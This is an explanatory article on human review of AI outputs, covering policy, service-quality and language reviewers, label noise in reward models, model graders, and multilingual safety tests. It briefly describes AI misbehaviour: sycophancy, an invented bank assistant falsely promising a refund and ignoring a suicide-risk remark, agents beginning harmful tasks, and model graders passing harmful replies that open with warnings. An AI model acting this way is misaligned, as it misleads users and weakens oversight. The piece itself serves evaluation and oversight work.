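# Human review of AI outputs: who reviews, how failures are labelled, and what it costs to keep the standards current

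## What human review of AI outputs is

Human review of AI outputs means paying people, called reviewers, to read what an AI system produces and judge it against a written standard. The output may be a chatbot's reply, a summary, a piece of code or an action such as issuing a refund. Organisations use reviewers' verdicts to stop bad outputs before they do harm, estimate how often a system fails, and train later versions of it.

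Google and OpenAI both have people review conversations from their public chatbots. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), human reviewers read a subset of chats with Gemini, assess whether the replies were low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones. *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, by the journalist Cox (2026), describes hundreds of contractors who do similar work for OpenAI. They read a prompt from a ChatGPT user, summarise what they believe the user wants, then rate and critique a set of replies.

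Reviewing AI outputs differs from labelling raw training data, such as outlining cyclists in street photographs, because the reviewer judges something an AI system made. A reviewer's verdict may therefore no longer apply once the developer changes the system. The two jobs overlap when reviewers also write improved answers, as Google's do, because the company then uses those answers to improve its models.

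Users who give a thumbs up or down apply no written standard and often cannot tell whether an answer is right. In their guide *AI Evals*, Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar recommend negative feedback as one way to find conversations worth reading, but point out that it misses every problem users do not report. Google also treats feedback as a starting point, and has specially trained teams review it along with the conversation it refers to.

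Content moderators judge what people post and can remove a post or close an account, whereas reviewers of AI outputs judge the organisation's own product. Both use many of the same techniques. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) samples and labels content to estimate how much of it breaks a platform's rules, and a company can measure its assistant's mistakes in the same way. Sometimes the same people do both jobs. Google's reviewers also read chats to enforce its terms of service, which involves judging the user.

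### An invented case and the terms it needs

Later sections return to the following invented case. A customer writes to a bank's AI assistant in Spanish, asking for a refund of a 35-euro overdraft fee and adding that with this debt life is no longer worth living ("con esta deuda ya no vale la pena vivir"). The assistant answers in fluent, polite Spanish that the bank will refund the fee within two days. The bank's rules do not allow this refund, and the reply does not address the customer's last remark.

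A policy reviewer would compare the promise with the bank's refund rules and mark it as a breach. A service-quality reviewer would check whether the customer got a correct answer and a workable next step. A language reviewer would judge whether the Spanish suits a customer from that country, and whether the remark about life is a common exaggeration there or meant literally. A safety reviewer would treat the remark as a possible sign of suicide risk and check whether the reply acknowledged it, offered a crisis line and brought in a human colleague.

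All four work from a judgement standard, which is the set of rules, examples and thresholds reviewers use to decide, in the version in force that day. The bank's standard might, for example, allow the assistant to offer a fee refund only if the bank charged the fee in error. A label is the recorded verdict on one output, such as "invented a refund rule, major". Reviewers choose labels from a taxonomy, a fixed list of defined categories, so that two people who see the same fault put it in the same category.

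A reference set, or gold set, is a collection of outputs that experts have labelled. A company tests its other reviewers by having them label the same outputs and comparing their labels with the experts'. It can do the same with a model grader, which is an AI model that labels outputs in place of a person (also called an LLM judge or autograder). Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes human graders as slow and expensive, but also as the standard teams use to calibrate model graders.

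### Approval, measurement and training

Approval happens before an output takes effect. The assistant drafts the refund reply, and a bank employee accepts, edits or rejects it before the customer sees anything. Apache Airflow's *Human-in-the-Loop (HITL) Review For Agentic Operators* documents this step in software for automated workflows. After the AI agent's first output, the run halts until a person approves or rejects the output, or until the run reaches a limit on time or rounds of changes. One person is usually enough, provided they have the authority to refuse. Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority.

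Each mistake the approver misses reaches a customer, so few misses are acceptable. According to Aalto University, how few depends on how damaging and how reversible an error is, whether the task calls for expert judgement or accountability, and whether the output affects someone's rights, access, safety or opportunities. An internal summary with a clumsy sentence can go out unread, but safety alone is reason enough to read the reply to the bank's customer first. Adding approvers helps only if they have time to disagree. University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical staff member with dozens of cases waiting, who can clear the queue fastest by approving them. A second person under the same pressure would probably approve the same things.

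To measure how often an assistant fails, reviewers read a sample of conversations that have already taken place, and the company infers the failure rate for the rest. A single wrong verdict has little effect on the estimate, but a consistent bias can make it badly wrong. Suppose that 2% of the assistant's replies are failures, and that reviewers catch 80% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of good replies. In 1,000 replies, they flag 16 of the 20 failures and 49 of the 980 good replies, so they report a failure rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate. If the company has learned both error rates from a reference set, it can recover the true rate by calculating (6.5 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5), which gives 2%. The estimate can therefore be accurate even when reviewers make quite large errors, provided the company knows the error rates and they stay the same from month to month.

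Researchers disagree about how many people should read each sampled output. *AI Evals* recommends a single domain expert for most small and medium-sized companies, because having one decision-maker removes conflicts between reviewers. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also favours one rating per item, because on a fixed budget, rating many documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. In contrast, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that collecting more ratings per item, as many as 100, made a comparison of two models more reproducible. The stable-ranking study had only three ratings per item to draw on, so it could not have detected a benefit that appears at twenty or a hundred.

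*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) took raters' individual habits into account and found that even more raters were needed. The best number per item rose from 9 to 20 for a set of toxicity ratings, and from 40 to 100 for DICES, a collection of safety ratings of chatbot conversations. Those figures apply to research that must tell two models apart on questions where people honestly disagree. A bank checking whether its assistant invents refund rules can compare each reply with a written rule, so one or two careful readers per reply will probably be enough.

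Rating for training works on a much larger scale. Reviewers usually see two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which predicts how the reviewers would score new replies, and adjust the assistant to earn higher scores. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that this procedure normally assumes one rating per pair. Some projects collect more. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), which deals with assistants that leak private information, used two to six people per prompt, with a median of two. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Raters also sometimes change their own choices. When ten people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they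 preferred the same reply in 68% of them.

Reward model training can tolerate a good deal of labelling error. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model trained with 25% random label noise performed close to one trained without it. Wu found more cause for concern after randomly flipping labels in HH-RLHF, a public dataset. The average margin by which a reward model scored the preferred reply above the other halved at about 16% flipped labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. The usual accuracy figure fell by less than one percentage point with 10% of labels flipped, so the problem would be easy to miss.

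The effect of the errors depended heavily on which comparisons were mislabelled. With 30% of the labels flipped, the small model reversed its preference on 23% of pairs when Wu flipped the clearest comparisons, and on 40% when Wu flipped the closest. Human errors are probably concentrated in the close comparisons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" judgements for its tests because raters had been so inconsistent about "slightly better".

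Nobody knows exactly how many labels are wrong to begin with. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimated the noise in public preference datasets at 1.4% to 48%, with 39% for HH-RLHF. Wu cites only 63% agreement between that dataset's researchers and its annotators, so much of the "noise" may be disagreement. Wu's flipped labels therefore added to existing errors, which may partly explain why *Beyond Binary Preferences* found more tolerance for label errors in another dataset.

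At this scale, one bad rater does little damage. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor who had worked for various AI companies and either chose replies at random or deliberately picked the worst. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of other raters. In an approval queue, the bad replies would reach customers at once.

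One review can serve more than one purpose. *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) proposes a system that forwards uncertain cases to human experts, whose decisions developers can later use to train the model. These cases are harder than average, however, so they would give a poor estimate of how often the system fails.

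### From selection to test

In the bank case, the reply could easily go unreviewed. The customer has just read that the money is coming back, so they are more likely to press thumbs up than thumbs down. If the bank reads a random 1% of conversations, it has a 99% chance of missing this one. *AI Evals* lists more targeted methods, such as grouping similar conversations and reading a few from each group, checking extreme values such as slow responses, or using a model to flag likely failures. A model tends to flag the kinds of failure it can already detect, so Husain and Shankar keep some random conversations in every batch. Suppose the bank finds this reply by searching for replies that promise refunds.

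The reviewer reads the whole conversation with the refund rules at hand, and also has to check the account to see whether the bank paid the refund. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, since an assistant may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A reviewer who doesn't know Spanish could use machine translation, but *AI Evals* warns that translation often loses meaning and recommends someone who knows both the language and the culture. OpenAI's contractors write a summary of the request before they rate, and a summary such as "wants a fee back" would leave out the more serious half of this message.

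The reviewer then records a label. *AI Evals* prefers pass or fail to a scale of 1 to 5, because people differ over what separates a 3 from a 4 and often settle on the middle. The bank's reply fails, and the reviewer has to say how. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals*, advise beginners to focus on the first failure in a record, since early errors can cause later ones. A reviewer who followed that advice here would write "invented a refund rule, major" and might leave out the unanswered remark. Husain and Shankar also allow separate tags for independent failures. These two are independent, so the reply needs a second label, perhaps "ignored a possible suicide risk, critical".

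A case with that label cannot wait for the rest of the process, so the reviewer escalates it, which means passing it to someone with more knowledge or authority. Here, that is someone who can contact the customer. Cox reported that OpenAI's contractors have instructions to escalate tasks with potential safety concerns.

A second reviewer labels the reply without seeing the first verdict. Suppose this reviewer calls the false promise minor because the sum is small. Under the procedure in *AI Evals*, the two reviewers work out which part of the standard they read differently, the team adds a rule or example to cover the case, and reviewers relabel the affected outputs. If the two still disagree, an expert decides and records the reason, which is called adjudication. Cox found that on OpenAI projects, some of which include more than ten thousand contractors, people who check others' work also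 look for signs that a colleague has used AI to do it.

The bank stores the conversation, the labels, the reasons and the version of the standard in force. It should also store how the reply entered the batch, because ten failures in a random sample and ten from a targeted search support very different conclusions. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) includes a reporting checklist on which researchers state who the reviewers were, how many took part, how independently they worked, and whether they saw all outputs, a random sample or deliberately chosen rare cases. Keeping such records reduces users' privacy. Google, for example, keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

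Somebody then has to act on the record. The bank might give the assistant the refund rules to consult, or add a software check that blocks any promise of money the payment system has not approved. It can also turn the case into a test and run it before every later release. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tests drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. In one of its examples, which is close to the bank case, an assistant handling a frustrated customer's refund must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund within a limit and show empathy.

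Ordinary code can check the limit, but empathy needs a judge. If that judge is a model, *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (Husain and Shankar, 2026) recommends 100 to 200 expert-labelled examples for each type of failure, including passes. The bank's reply is one such example. The passes matter because, as Anthropic warns, one-sided tests lead to one-sided optimisation. If the bank tests only refunds that the assistant should refuse, the assistant may also end up refusing customers who were charged a fee by mistake.

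## Policy reviewers and service-quality reviewers

The bank's reply raises two separate questions: whether the bank allows it (policy) and whether it serves the customer well (service quality).

Policy reviewers and service-quality reviewers can judge the same reply differently. Suppose the assistant could issue refunds itself, and the 35 euros reached the customer's account the next day. The service was good, because the customer asked for money back, got a clear and polite answer, and received the money. But the bank had charged the fee correctly, so the refund broke its rules. Now suppose the assistant had written only "This fee is not refundable." That reply follows the refund rules, but it doesn't explain why the bank charged the fee or how to dispute it. The original reply, which promised a refund that never came, should fail both reviews, but a service-quality reviewer who didn't check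 the account could easily pass it.

A combined score hides these differences. Suppose the bank tests two versions of its assistant and averages the share of replies that pass policy review with the share that pass service review. Version A passes 90% on both. Version B passes 99% on policy and 81% on service. Both score 90, but over 10,000 conversations version A breaks the rules 1,000 times and version B 100 times. Version A probably needs a software check on refunds, and version B needs better explanations.

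### Applying someone else's rules

Policy reviewers apply rules that other people wrote, including rules they disagree with. A reviewer may believe that a bank should refund 35 euros to anyone in debt, but must still label the refund a breach if the rules forbid it. If reviewers followed their sympathies, the bank's reported failure rate would depend on which reviewers did the labelling.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people and AI models judge whether an image breaks the policies they are given. The test had 2,000 questions about 265 images. In some questions 262 of the images broke the policies, and in others the same images complied, so nobody could answer reliably from the image alone.

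The policies often differed by only a clause or two. One privacy policy, written for a social media site, blocks identity documents, bank cards, and visible phone numbers and addresses, but allows faces and number plates. A policy for a street-view service also blocks faces and number plates, so a selfie passes the first policy and fails the second. A third policy, for a page where customers upload proof of identity, blocks everything except identity documents and bank cards, so the selfie fails but a photo of a passport passes.

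Some of the policies also require reviewers to pass content that most people would want to stop. One policy on text within images blocks hate speech, swearing and sexual advertising, but leaves scams to other rules. A reviewer applying it has to pass an image that promises a "Free Prize", even if it is obviously a scam.

Each question combined seven policies, one for each area of risk, and an image failed if it broke any of them. This suits policy review better than an average score would, because complying with six policies doesn't make up for breaking the seventh.

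Song and colleagues produced the correct answers by separating the facts from the rules. Three AI models answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it contained a clearly identifiable face, and the majority answer counted. Software then applied the policies to those facts. The bank's reviewers could likewise record whether the bank charged the fee in error and whether the assistant promised money before applying the refund rule. If two reviewers disagreed, the bank could see whether they had read the account or the rule differently.

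The human audit had two parts. In the first, people saw the image and the full set of policies but not the correct answer. They had to judge only the visible evidence under the policies supplied, not apply personal preferences or a general idea of what is safe. If an image was ambiguous, they had to choose the answer that best fitted the text and note the ambiguity. They answered correctly 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other. In the second part, people saw the answer marked correct and judged whether it was reasonable. They accepted 95% of the answers in both halves.

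Song and colleagues conclude that people can easily misjudge a case even when its label is sound, because a small clause changes the answer. But some of the apparent errors may be faults in the labels. If 5% of the labels are unsound, they could account for up to five of the 10 to 12 errors per hundred. People who have already seen an answer may also accept it too readily, in which case the labels are worse than the audit suggests.

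The test was also easier than most policy work in one respect, because every policy depended only on yes-or-no facts. A bank's rules may contain phrases such as "exceptional hardship" that careful reviewers can interpret differently even when they agree about the facts. Song and colleagues did not test policies written like legal documents, and accuracy on those could well be lower than 88%.

The AI models in the study did worse than people, who averaged 89%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 74%, GPT-5.4 68% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57%. Newer models may have closed some of that gap, but the kind of mistake is also relevant to human reviewers. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a content-screening model, often recognised risky images but rarely changed its verdict when the policy changed. When one policy allowed an image and another blocked it, the model was right under both policies only about 3% of the time. Claude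 Sonnet 4.6 scored 17% and Gemini 3 Flash 92% on the privacy questions that used the identity-upload policy, which reverses the usual rule about documents. An experienced content moderator who joins the bank may have a similar problem, since habits learned under a previous employer's rules can interfere with reading the new ones.

Song and colleagues improved their model by training it on pairs of examples with the same image but different policies. When they removed the part of the training that compared the two examples in a pair, the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed violations and false alarms, fell from 77 to 59. People don't learn as models do, but the bank could try a similar exercise at little cost by showing new reviewers one refund reply under two versions of the rule and asking them to explain why the verdict changes.

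### Service quality and Project Lily

Service-quality reviewers have more factors to weigh than policy reviewers and less written guidance to rely on. They judge whether the assistant understood the request, gave accurate and complete information, used a suitable tone and solved the problem. OpenAI's Project Lily, which Cox reported on 14 September 2026, covers part of this work for ChatGPT.

Lily's contractors choose tasks from a dashboard and must summarise each request before rating the replies. This probably helps, because they decide what the user wanted before a fluent reply can make them think the user asked something easier. But a mistaken summary will affect every rating that follows.

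One of the instruction guides defines an excellent response as one that shows an understanding of the user's intent, is helpful and accurate, and has a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style. Much of the detailed guidance seems to concern style. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), a summary of Cox's report, reviewers look for stock AI phrasing, condescension, emojis and sycophancy. Sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, led OpenAI to withdraw a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

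The guide also forbids ChatGPT from posing as a person. ChatGPT may write that it found some information, but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". These are policy rules inside a quality guide, and a reviewer can apply them almost mechanically. Deciding whether a reply is "appropriately warm" takes more judgement, and the two standards can conflict. A reviewer might find "I know what that's like" the warmest reply to someone in debt, but would still have to mark it down.

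Although the definition mentions accuracy, Tech Times UK reports that Lily's reviewers flag only obvious mistakes, and infers that other teams check facts more closely. This division is reasonable because a contractor can't verify answers on every subject people bring to ChatGPT, but it limits what a high rating means. Such a reviewer would have no reason to doubt the bank assistant's promise of a refund, because the mistake is obvious only to someone who knows the refund rules. Someone comparing several possible replies to one prompt also can't see which would have solved the user's problem.

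The contractors' duty to escalate safety concerns also covers tasks that contain personal information. Project Lily is separate from the reviews OpenAI carries out when it detects that a user is planning to hurt someone, so a Lily contractor who read a user's message saying that life was no longer worth living would escalate the case.

### What reviewers see of users' private lives

Reviewers need context to judge whether a reply fits a request, and that context can be intimate. Cox found that the dashboard leaves out usernames but sometimes shows a summary of what the user has previously asked ChatGPT, occasionally including where they may live. Some users had asked ChatGPT not to share the conversation.

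OpenAI told Cox that before contractors see conversations, it runs them through a version of its Privacy Filter, an AI model that masks eight kinds of detail, including names, addresses, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. OpenAI reports that the public version found 98% of the personal details in a standard test. The version OpenAI uses internally has had further training, so its error rate may differ.

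OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and can mask too little or too much when it has little context, especially in short texts. It also says the filter is not an anonymisation tool. Even if the filter masked those eight categories perfectly, the text could still include details that a neighbour might recognise, such as an illness or a family dispute.

Masking can also remove information a reviewer needs. In OpenAI's example, the filter hides a project's launch date, so a reviewer couldn't tell whether a reply had stated the date correctly. Style reviewers can usually work without such details, but the bank's policy reviewers need them because they have to check the customer's account. The bank would therefore have to protect privacy by restricting who may open the case.

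OpenAI says it limits access to authorised staff and service providers, who must keep the material confidential, and that users can opt out of having their chats used to improve its models. Constantin (2026) notes in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked where it tells users that people may read their chats, and that it pointed to a help page after the report came out. Anthropic also confirmed that it uses human review for users who have opted in, and said it removes account identifiers first.

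Masking may not be enough to meet a company's legal obligations in the European Union. Constantin cites a September 2025 Court of Justice ruling that a company must inform people before it transfers their data, whether or not the recipient could identify them. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were.

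### A bank that reviewed its own assistant

Nubank, a bank with more than 100 million users, has published an example much closer to the invented case. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nubank's staff judged an assistant that answers customers who ask where their new card is.

Three operations analysts who knew this part of the business labelled each sample pass or fail and explained why, and the majority verdict became the reference label. They worked through five separate checks:

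| What the analysts checked | Samples |
|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 888 |
| Verification of what the customer entered | 90 |
| Use of card delivery data | 816 |
| Conciseness | 246 |
| Completeness of the resolution | 90 |

Three analysts reviewed each of the 2,130 samples, producing 6,390 verdicts. Nubank then used the verdicts and written reasons to improve the instructions for model graders, so that it could test new versions of the assistant without asking the analysts each time. On the four checks with published accuracy figures, the graders matched the analysts on 73% to 89% of test samples. The highest figure, for the customer input check, comes from only 27 samples. The grader got 24 of them right, and always giving the most common answer would have got 21 right.

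Nubank tried ten new versions of the assistant on real customers. It measured satisfaction mainly by asking customers, straight after the conversation, how likely they were to recommend the service. The resulting score rose by 37 percentage points over the original assistant, and the share of customers who solved their problem without a human employee rose by 29 points. Versions that failed fewer of the checks tended to satisfy customers more. The two versions whose failures fell most, by about 20 to 25 points, had the largest gains in satisfaction, while a version that barely improved on the checks had only a slight gain.

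This is good evidence that the analysts were checking things customers cared about. Their reviews showed the developers what to fix, but much of the improvement probably came from new tools. The original assistant could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, whereas later versions could track deliveries and reissue cards.

Nubank also learned more from separate checks than it would have from a combined score. When it replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, failures fell on every check except conciseness, because GPT-5 wrote longer answers. Even so, customers were more satisfied. A combined score would not have shown the wordiness, and a team that cared mainly about brevity might have rejected the better assistant.

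Gupta and colleagues report satisfaction gains for four other assistants. The one that helps customers with overdue loans gained 40 points but still scored 23.6 points below human experts, the largest gap of the five. Human agents also receive the conversations the assistants hand over, which are probably harder, so the gap might be wider on equally difficult cases.

None of the five checks directly tests whether the assistant followed Nubank's rules. The company treats compliance as a design principle separate from correctness and a pleasant manner, and handles it partly through mandatory checks built into the system. Satisfaction scores could not detect rule violations, just as a thumbs up could not reveal the false refund promise.

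### Profiles of the two roles

Policy reviewers need to be comfortable applying detailed rules to cases that don't fit them neatly, so a bank might recruit them from its compliance or complaints teams. Service-quality reviewers need to be able to tell whether a problem has been solved, so experienced support staff, such as Nubank's analysts, suit the work. Lily's contractors judge style across almost any subject, so they probably need a good sense of language more than knowledge of a particular business.

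Reviewers' training should depend on how much of their standard is open to interpretation. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used 30 questions that contact centres ask when they review their staff, and classed 20 as subjective and 10 as objective. Before applying the questions, reviewers completed three rounds of training and calibration on written guidelines. Service-quality reviewers at the bank would need similar practice in comparing verdicts on tone and completeness, while policy reviewers would gain more from near-identical cases with opposite answers.

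The time each item takes depends mostly on what the reviewer has to look up or compare. Reading a 400-word conversation takes less than two minutes at 240 words a minute. The bank's policy reviewer then has to check the account and find the relevant rule, so five minutes would be a reasonable allowance. A service-quality reviewer who compares four 300-word replies needs five minutes to read them before writing a critique. These are estimates for planning, and the bank should time its own reviewers on a trial batch.

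A policy reviewer should have the authority to declare a breach and, where review happens before sending, to stop the reply. They should not be able to change the rule or grant an exception. If the rule seems unclear or unfair, they apply their best reading of it and report the problem to whoever is responsible for the rule. A service-quality reviewer can ask for a clearer explanation or a different tone, but can't approve a refund just to please the customer. At a small company, one person may do both jobs. That person should record two verdicts, starting with policy.

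Policy reviewers often make mistakes by reading a rule too literally. Suppose the assistant offers the customer a "35-euro goodwill credit" instead of a refund. A reviewer who looks only for the word "refund" will pass the reply, even though the bank loses the same amount of money. The same reviewer might fail a reply that correctly explains when the bank gives refunds, because it contains the word. The bank can reduce both mistakes by stating the purpose of each rule next to its wording.

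Service-quality reviewers are more likely than policy reviewers to reward a pleasant style. Breaking the judgement into simple questions helps, but doesn't guarantee accuracy. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), human annotators checked 522 summaries of support cases by answering three yes-or-no questions about whether each summary covered the customer's issue, recorded what the agent had promised, and was true to the conversation. Even with a majority vote over three passes, their answers matched an expert auditor's labels less well than a model grader's did on almost every measure. A summary of the bank's false promise could also get a "yes" on all three questions, because none covers whether the agent was entitled to make the promise.

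The bank can test for this bias by writing the same wrong answer twice, once warmly and once curtly, and giving the two versions to different reviewers. If the warm version gets better marks for accuracy, style is influencing the reviewers' judgement of the facts.

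## Reviewers for different languages

The bank could machine-translate its assistant's Spanish replies and give the English versions to its existing policy and service-quality reviewers. They would probably catch the false promise, because "a refund within two days" is easy to translate, but the translation would hide other faults. If the assistant writes that the money will arrive *ahorita*, it can mean right now or some time later, depending on the country and the speaker, but the English version will give only one of those meanings. English also uses "you" for both *tú* and *usted*, so the reviewer can't tell whether the assistant was too familiar with the customer. *Sudaca*, an insult for South Americans, may come out as the neutral "South American".

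Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe similar losses in a test that government AI safety institutes ran in ten languages. The institutes mostly translated from English, but meaning can be lost in either direction. A request to "forge" handwriting became a request to copy it (*menyalin*) in Malay, which removed the hint of a crime. Translation can also hide that a reply is in the wrong language. One model answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English, which a reviewer who saw everything in English would not notice.

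Reviewers need to know the law where the user lives, which they can't learn from even a perfect translation. One prompt in the test was a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute reviewing the Cantonese replies pointed out that Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016. In Britain it lasts until the end of 2035, so the same request can be harmless in one country and unlawful in another. The risk of following advice also varies by country. In one Farsi reply, the model refused to reveal defence secrets but ended by recommending that the user share such information over apps like Telegram. To judge how risky that advice is, a reviewer needs to know who might be watching those apps in the user's country.

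### Language, culture and subject

Employers who advertise for a "native Spanish speaker" often assume the person has skills beyond speaking the language. A speaker can tell what a sentence means and whether it is natural, but knowing what people usually intend by it takes knowledge of the culture. Vij and colleagues found that replies in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid blunt refusals, which can seem rude. Farsi refusals often began with an explanation, or just offered a lawful alternative. A reviewer who had learned Farsi from a textbook might understand every sentence of such a reply and still record that the model had not refused.

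The third skill is knowledge of the subject. A reviewer doesn't learn when Canadian copyright expires by growing up in Hong Kong. A reviewer from the customer's country may know at once how seriously to take the remark about life, but not know when the bank refunds overdraft fees.

The bank should test the three skills separately. It could ask candidates to explain the difference between two similar sentences, interpret an indirect complaint, and apply the refund rule to an account. If nobody does well on all three, it can pair a language reviewer with a policy reviewer. The language reviewer writes a note on how the customer would understand the reply, and the policy reviewer uses the note to apply the rule.

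### BabelSafe

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) hired native speakers for *BabelSafe* at $12 an hour and, separately, legal professionals who worked in the language of the regulations at $30 an hour. BabelSafe is a set of 51,000 examples for training and testing guardrail models, which are AI models that screen requests and replies for unsafe content. It covers Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, Canadian French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. French appears twice because France and Canada have different rules.

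Most multilingual safety tests apply one general list of harms everywhere. Zhao and colleagues instead took their rules from 17 laws, draft laws and official guidelines. GPT-5 read each document in its original language, one article at a time, and listed what each article prohibited or required. It then split up complex rules, merged duplicates and sorted the results into categories. AI models used the rules to write requests and replies, some breaking a rule and others obeying it.

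The number of BabelSafe rules ranges from 10 for Turkish to 157 for Chinese, partly because the Chinese rules come from five documents and the Turkish rules from a single draft bill. The count also depends on how GPT-5 divided up the text, since the same law, the EU AI Act, produced 40 rules in Spanish, 41 in Dutch and 45 in Italian. Some sources are drafts or guidelines, so breaking a rule doesn't always mean breaking the law.

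Five AI models labelled each example as safe or unsafe under its rule, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those on which at least four agreed. Three legal professionals per language then rated how faithfully a sample of ten extracted rules reflected the original text, giving an average of 4.4 out of 5. Ten native speakers judged each of 80 sampled examples per language. Their individual verdicts matched the models' labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% on replies, which were deliberately borderline.

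When Zhao and colleagues took the majority verdict of the ten speakers, agreement with the labels on replies rose to 82.7%, which still left a disagreement on about one reply in six. Nobody can tell from these figures which side was right, since the labels came from models and the speakers were not lawyers. A company that hires one native speaker should therefore expect many debatable verdicts on difficult replies, but hiring ten costs ten times as much.

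The guardrail models missed most of the unsafe replies. BabelGuard-7B, which Zhao and colleagues trained partly on BabelSafe requests, caught 49% of them, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20B caught 44%. Both had access to the relevant rule and flagged almost no safe replies. Llama-Guard-3-1B caught 45% but also flagged 45% of the safe replies, so it did no better than chance. None of the other nine existing guardrails caught more than 24%. Those nine ran without the rules, and a general filter is unlikely to cover something as specific as a Turkish draft bill.

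BabelGuard-7B did about equally well on replies in every language, with F1 scores between 0.62 and 0.68. Borderline content seems to have been a bigger problem than language, at least for this model.

### The safety institutes' joint tests

The test that Vij and colleagues describe took place in the months before February 2025. Singapore led it, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The test covered Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu.

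Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered up to 699 prompts in each language. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, or tried to make the model ignore its instructions. A third model graded the replies as acceptable or unacceptable, and people who knew the language then did the same.

Human reviewers and the model grader disagreed on 18.9% of verdicts in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages they disagreed on 5% or less. The most common reason was that a reply began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the reply because of the warning, while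 the human reviewer thought its tone and detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

The grader could also be inconsistent between languages. In one Farsi story, a man with an Afghan name defends his town with illegal ammunition. The grader decided that this story endorsed illegal weapons, but it accepted the English version, in which the hero was called Caleb.

Japan's institute published a more detailed breakdown for 800 Japanese replies. People judged 111 of them unacceptable. The grader passed 59 of those 111 and rejected none of the replies that people accepted.

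Some of the differences between languages may come from the reviewers. Farsi and Telugu had one reviewer each, so nobody could check whether that person was unusually strict. Korea used four, who often disagreed and sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. The Japanese reviewers could see the grader's verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the real disagreement could be higher than 18.9%.

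Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report a follow-up test of AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The test covered nine languages, dropping Cantonese and Malay and adding Hindi. In each language, two agents each attempted 156 tasks that could lead to fraud or leaks of sensitive information. Human reviewers and two model graders then judged what the agents had done. This time the institutes left the graders' verdicts off the reviewers' main worksheet.

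Disagreement with people ranged from 15% to 36% across languages for one grader and from 23% to 41% for the other, whose developer lists only English as a supported language. Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Both graders were usually more lenient than people. For example, some agents began a harmful task and then paused to ask the user a question. People failed these agents for starting the task, but a grader might pass them because they hadn't finished it. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than people.

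Seah and colleagues caution against comparing these rates directly with the first test, because the models and tasks were different. Translation itself also caused some failures. If a translator changed a person's name in the task but not in the tool the agent had to use, the agent could fail for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Moderators by language

Published figures on how companies divide reviewers among languages come mainly from social media companies. They cover people who moderate users' posts, so they are only a rough guide to the review of AI outputs. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to report on their moderators' qualifications and language skills at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

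INACH, a network of organisations that oppose online hate, compared reports that Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube published between December 2024 and April 2025, and found very limited capacity for smaller languages. Even with 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, TikTok had none dedicated to Maltese or Irish (Kroet, 2024). It had reduced its English, French and German teams and added moderators who were not assigned to a language.

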